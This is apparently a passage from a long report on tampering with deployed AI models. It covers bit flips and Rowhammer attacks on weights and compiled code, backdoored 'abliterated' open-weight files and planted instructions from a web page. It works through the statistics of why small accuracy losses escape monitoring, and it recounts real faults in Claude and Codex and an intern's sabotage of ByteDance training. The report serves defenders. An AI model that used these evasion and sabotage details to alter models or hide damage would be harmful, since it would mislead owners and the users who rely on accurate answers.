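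An attacker could also use other components to change the weights. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the machine that hosts the model as the easiest target, because the model depends on that machine's operating system and drivers. The report also warns that a subtle change might make a model that writes code more likely to choose an unsafe software component or to weaken the checks that a program makes before it trusts a website.

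NVIDIA made the computing platform that Eclypsium attacked and was a partner in the demonstration, which Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes as a joint effort to show how such a compromise could escape traditional security controls. Yet an NVIDIA spokesperson, quoted by 何, replied that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access effectively block them. Eclypsium said that other companies' hardware was open to the same kind of attack.

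NVIDIA's reply is consistent with the demonstration, which required those protections to be off. The practical risk depends on how many servers run without them, which a demonstration on one platform cannot establish. Eclypsium itself said that the protections' value depends on how an owner configures and uses them.

Both companies had something to gain from the publicity. Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI data centers and had announced the previous December that it was joining NVIDIA's program for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA was promoting its own new security platform. Eclypsium shared the findings exclusively with CNN, which reported them in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and both found them credible and worth taking seriously.

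The attack's success is unsurprising, since anyone who can write to a computer's memory can change whatever is in it. The demonstration is more useful as evidence that a model can be tampered with after its owner has checked it. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report on an "integrity gap" between the file that an owner verified and the copy that is producing answers. An owner might confirm that the file is genuine, load it, and never look at the weights again. The demonstration doesn't show how often attackers get the access they need.

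### The model's file and the program that runs it

An attacker can also change the weights before anyone loads them, by editing the file that stores them. This doesn't require faulty memory or access to the running machine. The damage returns after every restart and affects every server that loads the file.

To tamper with the weights file, an attacker has to get into the place where the company stores it or persuade people to download an altered copy. The second may be easy, since many people already download "abliterated" models, which somebody has edited to remove the tendency to refuse requests. The editor finds the direction in the weights that corresponds to refusal and subtracts it. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery warns that any openly released model that somebody has edited could carry a backdoor.

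ProjectDiscovery argues that a backdoored model could pass its tests and answer every normal request until an input contained the trigger. Publishers can sign their files, as NVIDIA does for models in its catalog, so that users can tell if anyone has altered them since. This helps less with an abliterated model, because people download it for its altered weights. A signature would confirm who had published it, but comparing it with the original developer's copy could not show which changes were harmless.

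Such models give an attacker a simpler way to get the same result as bit flips, although whoever edits them usually changes a great many weights. The attacker may only have to upload a file and wait for someone to use it, rather than find a weak memory cell in the right place on a card shared with the victim.

A model also needs a program that multiplies and adds its weights in the right order. Developers often compile a model, translating its calculations into instructions for a particular processor. These instructions are also stored as bits in memory. Flipping one bit can change an operation or make the program read the wrong number, and the error recurs whenever that instruction runs. The model can then give wrong answers even though all its weights are correct.

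An attack on the code, like the two in Abumandour and colleagues' comparison, doesn't require the attacker to know the weights. This helps against a company that keeps its weights secret but runs them with widely available software, which the attacker can study. Further training would not repair the damage, because it changes the weights, not the code.

However, many bit flips in the code would probably crash the program, which an owner would notice at once. A Rowhammer attacker also still needs a weak memory cell that lines up with a useful bit, and the code has fewer bits to target because it is usually much smaller than the weights. A check on the weights alone would miss this kind of damage, so a defender has to check the program too.

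### Why would an administrator change only a few weights?

Rowhammer attackers change only a few bits because they can't change more in memory. Administrators, and intruders with the same rights, don't have this limit and could also delete the model, replace it or shut down the server.

If an attacker deleted the model, its owner would quickly notice and restore it from a copy, so an attacker who wants the harm to last needs the model to keep running. Replacing it with a completely different model might also attract attention, since language models can take up many gigabytes and the new one would differ in style and speed. Changing a few weights takes very little time and leaves the model the same size.

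Galil and colleagues' argument that small changes are harder to detect is only partly convincing here. People notice changes in the model's answers, and a single flip can reduce a model to gibberish while millions of small edits can leave it fluent. Making few changes mainly helps an attacker avoid detection by an owner who looks for signs of the attack itself, such as large data transfers over the network or long periods of unusual activity.

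Deniability may be a better reason to flip few bits. An investigator who found one wrong bit might blame a faulty chip, but an accident would be very hard to believe if 50 bits had flipped, each in a place where it did a lot of damage.

Some intruders may also have only limited control. A software bug might let them overwrite a few bytes at a time, or a compromised component might give them brief access to the memory before someone repairs the component. As with Rowhammer, they might be able to make only small changes.

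An administrator who has none of these reasons would probably leave the weights alone. Many chatbots follow written instructions that the operator stores alongside the model, and changing those takes no knowledge of neural networks. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let even an outsider's web page plant lasting instructions for a model running on someone's own computer, without changing any of its weights.

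## Why might nobody notice that a model has become worse?

An owner can usually spot a collapse within a few answers, but confirming a loss of two percentage points can take thousands of graded answers. The owner of a deployed model may have very few of these, because nobody grades most of its replies. An undamaged model's score can also differ by a point or more between two runs of the same test. Even an owner who notices a real drop will have many possible explanations that don't involve an attack.

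### How many graded answers does it take?

Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and each answer is independent of the others. It would get two test questions in a row wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and five in a row wrong only about once in 3,000 tries. A collapsed model that never answers correctly would get them all wrong, so even two wrong answers in a row are suspicious.

This reasoning works for a short, deliberate test but less well for live traffic, because a healthy model produces about four such pairs of wrong answers in every 100 requests.

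Now suppose accuracy falls to 78%. In 100 answers, the owner should expect 78 right instead of 80, but the count for a healthy model typically varies by about four in either direction. The owner needs a much larger sample, and has to decide how many false alarms to accept and how often the test should catch a real loss. A common choice is to accept a false alarm 5% of the time and catch a real loss 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. If the owner knows the old accuracy p₀ exactly and wants to detect a fall to p₁, the number of graded answers needed is about

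n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The two constants come from the bell curve, where 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 20% lies more than 0.842 above it. With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.78, the top of the fraction is 0.658 + 0.349 = 1.007. Dividing by 0.02 gives 50.3, and squaring that gives about 2,500 answers.

But the owner usually knows the old accuracy only from an earlier test, which was subject to chance as well. If the two tests use separate samples of questions, each sample needs

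n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

answers, which is about 5,100 in this example.

| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Answers needed if the old accuracy is known | Answers needed per sample if both are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 62 |
| 75% | 420 | 860 |
| 78% | 2,500 | 5,100 |
| 79% | 10,000 | 20,100 |

Halving the loss of accuracy roughly quadruples the number of graded answers needed to detect it. An owner who grades 50 answers a day would need about seven weeks to collect 2,500. A test with 200 questions would detect the fall to 78% only about 18% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that the model is intact.

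Frequent testing brings false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an owner who ran the test every day would get one about every 20 days. Reducing that to one every 1,000 days would require about 6,300 answers per test instead of 2,500.

### Running the same questions again

The owner can save a lot of work by reusing one set of questions, because the questions are then equally hard in both runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical test from 1947 to compare the two runs. The test ignores every question that got the same score both times and counts the rest as losses (right before, wrong now) or gains (wrong before, right now). If the model is no worse than before, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

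Suppose the owner tests the model twice on the same 1,000 questions. The second time, it gets 40 questions wrong that it had got right and 20 right that it had got wrong, so accuracy has fallen by two points. If losses and gains were equally likely, 40 or more of the 60 changes would be losses less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence of a real decline. If the owner had used a different set of 1,000 questions each time, chance alone would produce a fall of at least two points about 14% of the time.

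Rearranging Kübler and colleagues' formula gives the number of questions needed for the same 5% and 80% standards:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / δ²,

where f is the share of questions whose score changes and δ is the fall in accuracy. For a two-point fall, N is about 1,500 if 10% of the scores change and about 770 if 5% do. If the two runs were completely unrelated, 33% would change and the formula would give 5,100 again.

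Such calculations work on real test results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a similar calculation to choose test sizes for three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points. Tests of those sizes detected the difference 80–83% of the time, against a target of 80%.

Kübler and colleagues compared language models with versions altered to run faster or use less memory. One change to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. A drop that large had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of occurring randomly, but a common rule of thumb is to ignore any difference of up to two points.

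They also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model, using about 20,000 questions. That result is less secure because they tested 13 altered models. A drop like this would occur by chance 2.5% of the time in a single test, but more than a quarter of the time in at least one of 13. By their formula, a test of this size would also miss a real drop of 0.3 points about one time in three.

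An owner can shorten the test by removing questions whose scores hardly ever change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining set was a little over half the original size and kept 86–89% of the questions whose scores changed in two altered models. This is sensible for routine updates but riskier for detecting damage, because a changed weight might make the model fail exactly the questions it always got right before, which the shorter test leaves out.

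### Scores that change when the model hasn't

Language models usually pick each token partly at random. Testers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. It should then give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

The reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Just above 1, this format can store only multiples of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1.

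The order of addition can change with the number of processors or with how many requests the computer handles at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that providers process many users' requests together in batches, so a reply can depend partly on how busy the system is. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token can then differ too. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was more probable than "have" by six percentage points in one run and less probable by 0.01 points in another.

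Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always at temperature zero. On a test with 500 math problems, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. On a set of 30 competition problems, it reached 9.2 points for one model, or less than three problems. Calculating in 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that switching between the two common 16-bit formats changes a model's outputs even on identical hardware.

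Most of this noise cancels out on a large test. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unaltered model on different hardware or software, up to 2.8% of the scores changed, but overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points.

The noise is greater for agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the run that failed and "Let me check" in the run that succeeded.

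Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median variation they saw, detecting a two-point difference takes nine full runs of each version, or 4,500 attempts each. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs of each version, or 18,000 attempts each.

Repeating a test reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures separately. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. If two models near 50% accuracy each answered a separate sample of that size, once per question, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same questions and averaging several answers to each reduces this threshold to between two and four points.

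The choice of questions matters little to an owner who only wants to know whether a model has changed, because both runs use the same ones. Repeating the runs removes most of the remaining noise. But the choice does matter for estimating how much worse the model has become for its users, who ask different questions.

The questions can also be faulty. An OpenAI audit flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, as broken. If the flags are right, even a perfect model should pass only about 73% of the tasks on merit, yet the best models pass 80%. Part of the score therefore reflects something other than skill, and an owner cannot assume that a change of a few points means the model's ability has changed.

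Ordinary variation between training runs can hide a small, deliberate loss of accuracy. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes sabotage during training that aims to lower a model's accuracy by one to three points, which is within that variation.

### Live requests have no answer key

All of these calculations work only if somebody knows the right answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a system in live use "does not observe accuracy". A person who asks a chatbot about tax law usually doesn't know the answer, and the chatbot's owner may never find out whether the reply was right. In medicine, where the stakes are high, correct answers are often delayed, costly or impractical to obtain, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025).

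The US standards agency NIST held workshops on this problem in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) concludes that good practice for checking AI systems after release is still at an early stage. Mondaq's summary of the findings lists the lack of reliable answer keys at scale as one of the main obstacles.

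Owners can use another language model to grade the replies, but the grader can introduce errors of its own. *MARO* (2026) cites research in which AI graders favored longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. They can also give the same reply different grades on different runs. A grader with a constant bias could still reveal a decline, because the bias would affect scores from both before and after the damage. But a grader that favors long answers could hide a decline if the damage also made replies longer.

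Another option is to watch for signs of trouble that can be detected without knowing the right answer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested this on models whose accuracy fell during long conversations. Measures of coherence and stability did not fall with accuracy, because the failing models' replies stayed coherent and became more alike. None of the early-warning methods passed the paper's tests. The accuracy loss came from long conversations rather than damaged weights, but models with damaged weights can also give fluent wrong answers, so the same measures could easily miss the damage.

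Much ordinary monitoring ignores the text a model produces. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the standard checks count error messages, measure response times and confirm that the system is running, so a model could pass all of them while giving wrong answers. The paper classifies 53% of the public incidents that it could verify as silent. The true share is probably higher, because undiscovered incidents go unreported.

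*Evaluation Blindness* recommends also tracking reply length and how similar replies are to earlier ones. These checks would catch some damage, but not all. Wang and colleagues used one search method to choose 64 single-bit flips in Mistral-7B. At least 31 of them destroyed half or more of the model's accuracy without making any one answer dominate.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method designed to detect changes in the incoming data that make an intact model less accurate, with statistical guarantees under certain assumptions. A damaged weight is a different problem because it changes the model itself, and the data may stay the same.

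People who talk to a model directly may notice a decline that these measures miss. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that drops in quality are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in automated work until about three tasks later. The mistake that someone finally sees may come well after the reply that caused it.

### Losses that disappear in an average

A model can become dangerous at one task while its average score barely changes. Suppose it handles 50 equally common tasks with 80% accuracy on each, and its accuracy on one of them falls to 30%. The overall average then falls by one point. By the first formula, detecting that drop takes about 10,000 graded answers.

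Testing each task separately is far more efficient. The owner could ask 15 questions on each of the 50 tasks and investigate any task on which the model gets fewer than seven right. This would catch the damaged task about 87% of the time, and a healthy model would cause a false alarm in only about 4% of these 750-question tests. But this works only if the owner thought of the damaged task in advance and wrote questions for it.

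Kübler and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test. Pooling all the questions works best when a model gets slightly worse at everything, and looking for the largest drop on any single task works best when only one task has suffered. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.11 points overall. If the model were no worse than the original, chance would produce a pooled result at least that bad 21% of the time, but a largest single-task drop at least as bad as this one only 1.4% of the time. The loss may have been mainly in one task, but with 13 altered models, the result could also have been luck.

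Averaging over several machines also hides damage. If a company runs a model on 100 servers and the copy on one of them starts getting every answer wrong, the average accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.2%. Some users would get nonsense, but most would see nothing wrong. Averaging over time has the same effect. A two-point loss that begins on the 21st of the month lowers that month's average by only about 0.7 points.

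### Complaints and the wrong explanation

If the owner has no graded answers, complaints may be the first sign that the model has become worse. Suppose a model gets 100,000 requests a day, and one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint. At 80% accuracy, the owner receives about 20 complaints a day. At 78%, the owner receives about 22. The daily count varies randomly by about four or five, so it would take roughly a month to detect the increase by the 5% and 80% standards used above, even if nothing else affected the number of complaints.

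People complain more about a model after a price rise or after reading that other users are unhappy. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about worse models often turn out to be unfounded. An owner who has investigated several false alarms may reasonably be slow to investigate the next one. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports of what proved to be real faults were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

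Even when the owner accepts that accuracy has fallen, the cause may be unclear, because users may have started asking harder questions. If a model gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a third of the questions are hard, its overall accuracy is 80%. If the share of hard questions rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 78%, although the model is as good as before.

When a model gets worse, people also often suspect a change to the instructions or software around it, and they are often right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a 3% drop on one test to an added instruction to keep replies short. Kübler and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 57% to 18% in a compressed version of a large model. The drop was much smaller when they ran the same weights with different software, so they concluded that a bug in the first program had probably caused it.

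Since such faults are surely far more common than attacks on the weights, an owner is right to check them first. But the usual remedy can seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a few bits flip in memory shortly after a software update. The owner blames the update and goes back to the old version, which means restarting the program and reloading the weights from an intact file. The model recovers, and the owner concludes that the update was at fault. But the weak memory or the intruder is still there, and the restart has erased the evidence in memory.

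Many owners would not suspect the weights, because they verified the file before loading it, even if they never checked the copy in memory. Repeated checks would help, but Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the questions experts have not settled. An owner can avoid much of the statistical difficulty by comparing the model's raw outputs on the same inputs over time, since an output can change even if its score does not.

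### Does damage that nobody notices matter?

A loss that takes thousands of answers to detect may be too small to worry about. Owners already accept such losses when they compress a model. Kübler and colleagues point out that a compressed model can be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate, because it is cheaper and faster. It would be odd to accept a half-point loss from compression but treat the same loss from a flipped bit as a serious problem.

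The argument works well when a model has few uses and its errors do little harm. Someone who asks it 20 ordinary questions a day already gets about four wrong answers. A two-point loss in accuracy adds one more every two or three days. If that person checks anything important, the damage hardly matters, and a careful search for it would take more effort than it saved.

A heavily used model can do a lot of harm before anyone confirms that it has become worse, because every request can add a wrong answer but the owner grades only a few of the answers. Rao and colleagues note that products containing AI serve billions of people. If a model handles a million requests a day and its owner grades 50 of them, a drop of two percentage points in accuracy causes 20,000 extra wrong answers a day and takes about 50 days to confirm. By then, the model has given a million extra wrong answers.

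A smaller loss of accuracy could produce more wrong answers in total, because it takes longer to confirm. When accuracy starts near 80%, the first formula gives roughly 1/δ² graded answers, where δ is the loss. If the owner grades g of the model's R answers each day, confirming the loss takes 1/(gδ²) days. The model gives Rδ extra wrong answers a day, so the total is R/(gδ). Halving the loss from two points to one therefore doubles the total to two million over 200 days, if the damage lasts that long and nothing else reveals it. A weekly restart from an intact file would limit the total to 140,000 for the two-point loss and 70,000 for the one-point loss, if the damage did not return after a restart.

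Small losses also add up in long tasks. If an agent must get 50 steps right in a row, a fall from 99% to 98% accuracy per step reduces its chance of finishing from 61% to 36%. This is serious for anyone who relies on the agent, but it is also much easier to notice, because the owner would need to check only about 25 attempts.

Overall accuracy barely changes when the errors fall on rare but critical requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about a medical emergency, and a damaged model gets half of these wrong when it used to get them all right. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points, and detecting that drop from overall accuracy alone would take about 400 million graded answers. Yet at a million requests a day, 50 people a day would get a wrong answer in an emergency. An owner who regularly tested the model on 20 emergency questions would almost certainly notice the problem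 in the first test after the damage.

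## How long have real faults and sabotage in AI systems gone unseen?

Popular AI products have given worse answers for days or weeks before their makers fixed the cause, and users often noticed the decline before the makers' own tests detected it. Faulty processors can stay in service for months. The cases below give some idea of how long a company can take to discover a fault, though none was an attack on a model's weights.

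### Processors that make silent mistakes

In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) described a processor that got some calculations wrong without raising an alarm. The fault affected a program that decompressed stored files. The program first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size came out as zero. One of the processor's cores, the units that carry out calculations, always gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which should be 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52.

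The only sign of trouble was missing files. The faulty machine's logs showed no errors, so several teams had to record every step on every machine to find it. They then had to search 430,000 lines of machine instructions for the cause. Dixit and colleagues say that such errors can take months to debug. By then, Facebook had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported the same kind of problem at Google, with a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

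More recent figures are similar. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in 1,000 processors in Google's data centers causes silent errors. The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and the true rates are probably higher because tests miss some faults. Meta (2025) also reports a rate of about one in 1,000 devices.

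Faulty chips produce wrong outputs only occasionally. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs on specialized AI chips, and the median faulty chip produced one wrong output for about every 45 days of checking. But the checks covered only 1% of the running time. If the errors were spread evenly, the checks would catch one from the median faulty chip about once every 12 years.

Google uses several methods to find defective machines. For one widely used type of machine, it found 12% of the defective ones in a few days of testing before use, 29% in later tests, 49% by monitoring for suspicious events, and the remaining 10% through checks built into important software. So 88% of the defective machines it found were already in service.

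Meta tests all its machines every 45 to 60 days, usually during maintenance. If a fault began at a random time, the next of these tests would come three to four weeks later on average, and detection would take longer if that test missed the fault. Meta also runs much shorter tests alongside normal work, which cover all its machines within days.

### What faulty chips do to a model in training

A silent error during training can end up in the saved weights, so reloading the model doesn't remove it. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent errors, and that Google estimated one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

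Those counts include only the errors that someone noticed. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors. If one in 1,000 was faulty and each faulty processor made an error every 45 days, there would have been about 19 errors in 54 days, three times the number of interruptions. The comparison is rough because it applies Google's error rate to Meta's hardware and treats a median as an average, but it suggests that many errors don't stop training.

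Ma and colleagues studied what happens when a model keeps training on faulty hardware. They borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withheld from customers because of silent errors. They trained the same language model on each of these machines and on a healthy one, using a setup in which all healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

Engineers usually watch the training loss, but on its own it would have given them no reason to suspect a fault, because it looked the same on every machine. Yet the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too.

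Most of this drift seems to have done little harm. The researchers also used the machines to fine-tune Mistral-7B, that is, to train the existing model further for particular tasks. Most of the resulting models scored about as well as the one from the healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training examples differently.

One model trained on a faulty machine scored 0% on a reading test, while the model trained on a healthy machine scored 90.8%. The faulty machine's loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. The same machine produced normal models for two other tasks, so a good result from one training job doesn't prove that the hardware is sound.

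These 15 machines had all failed the provider's tests, so the experiment can't show what happens on machines whose faults the tests miss. There may be many such machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of silent faults at the company, which owns TikTok.

Wan and colleagues also report that failures that produce an error message take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. In one case of silent corruption they describe, finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of testing, because the error appeared only with certain data and not every time.

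ByteDance has since developed a quicker method for the hardest cases. It divides the machines into groups and reruns a small version of the training job on each to see which group fails. It then regroups the machines and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the one that was in the failing group both times. The method works only if someone already suspects a fault and the error reappears during the rerun.

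The suspicion often comes from a "NaN", the code a computer stores when a calculation has no meaningful result. ByteDance recorded 148 NaN incidents in three months, though software bugs and bad data can also cause them. An error that produces an ordinary but wrong number gives no such warning, and Meta says such errors can take weeks or months to show any effect on training.

Automatic detectors also find large errors more easily than small ones. In *TrainSDC* (2026), researchers tested a detector on two small language models by deliberately corrupting some of the numbers during training. The detector caught 41–43% of errors affecting 10 numbers and 78–86% of those affecting 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without errors.

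The missed errors may not matter much. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some injected errors looked like harmless rounding noise, while others caused sudden jumps in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. Their detector checks for potentially harmful weight updates, and repeating the latest training step usually limited the damage.

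There is much less evidence about models that are answering users. Meta warns that one faulty machine can give wrong results to thousands of people and that small errors take a lot of work to trace, but it doesn't report how often this happens. The best accounts of quality loss in models in use involve software faults.

### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers to some users. According to Anthropic's postmortem, users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't start investigating until late in the month.

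One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the bug began, though the fix took longer to reach some other platforms.

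About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original, so some users got repeated bad replies while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Another bug, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The bug lasted three days in two models and eight days in Sonnet 4.

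The remaining bug was in the software that compiles Claude for Google's AI chips. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, but it sometimes dropped the best one. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. They reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 after about ten days, and for Claude Opus 3 about a week later, after noticing complaints from its users.

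The first public explanation covered only part of this. Willison quotes a notice from Anthropic that describes 56.5 hours of lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of updates on the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12 and declared the incident resolved on September 17. Early estimates of how long a fault has lasted may therefore be far too short.

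#### Why the company's tests missed them

Anthropic says its tests did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming tool that writes one bad line may notice and correct it, and so still pass the test. The score doesn't show that such mistakes make the user's session slower and clumsier.

The scores were also too noisy to reveal small losses. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 80% of requests right and every misrouted request failed. At first, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.64 percentage points, which would take about 24,000 graded answers to detect by the calculation in the previous section. In the worst hour it would have fallen by almost 13 points, and 70 answers would have been enough to detect the drop. The real losses were presumably smaller, since many misrouted requests must still have got a good answer. Anthropic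 reports how many requests the bug affected but not how much it reduced accuracy.

A test can also miss a fault because the test takes a different route through the system than customers' requests do. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch problems like the misrouting.

Engineers didn't find the cause from complaints alone, because privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not reported and the three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the change that made the misrouting worse, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine.

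The approximation bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

### Similar cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

After OpenAI released a new model for Codex, its programming tool, in September 2025, more and more users said that the tool had become worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the company's main product statistics nor its employees' own use immediately showed a problem. OpenAI nevertheless assigned a team to investigate full time.

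The team found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Quality also fell when Codex summarized a long conversation to make room for more text. Users were having more of these conversations, so some of the decline they noticed came from how they used the tool.

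*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes a fault in the Codex program that OpenAI's full-time investigation had missed. The fault was in the program that people install, not in the model. By this account, it first reached users on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and johnzfitch reported the cause 99 days later, on January 8, 2026.

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in its products, none of which altered the model's weights. The company began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problem. By April 14, the business press had reported on the complaints (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic published its explanation on April 23.

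Anthropic made one of the changes deliberately. On March 4, it reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, and it told users about the change in a message in the program. This is weak evidence about detection, since Anthropic knew what it had done and had only misjudged how much users would mind.

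A more relevant bug, introduced on March 26, made Claude seem forgetful and repeat itself. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once after a conversation had been idle for over an hour, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The bug had passed several code reviews and automatic tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard for staff to reproduce, and they took over a week to find the cause.

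| Fault | How long it lasted | Reported effect | Outward sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | worse answers for some users |
| Claude: improbable tokens, 2025 | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | a small share of users saw foreign characters | Thai or Chinese text in English replies |
| Claude: dropped tokens, 2025 | about 10 days in Haiku 3.5, 18 in Opus 3 | not measured | erratic quality |
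| Codex: fault in the installed program, 2025–26 | 99 days until a user reported the cause | no effect on the model | an outside user's investigation |
| Claude Code: less reasoning, 2026 | 34 days | slightly lower scores in the company's tests | users found it less intelligent |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | not measured | forgetfulness and repetition |
| Claude Code: instruction to be brief, 2026 | 4 days | 3% lower on one test | a wider set of tests |

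The last of these faults was the only one Anthropic found mainly through its own measurements, and by then it was already investigating complaints. The instruction that caused it had passed several weeks of internal testing before release. Anthropic discovered the damage when it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests.

### The intern at ByteDance

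Those faults were all accidents, but in October 2024 ByteDance confirmed a case of sabotage. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, the company said that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The intern worked on the advertising technology team. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university and industry associations.

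According to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, rumors spread online that the intern was angry about how the team shared its resources and had caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called that figure exaggerated but didn't disclose the real one, and said the incident had not affected its business. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024) put the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance has not confirmed that amount.

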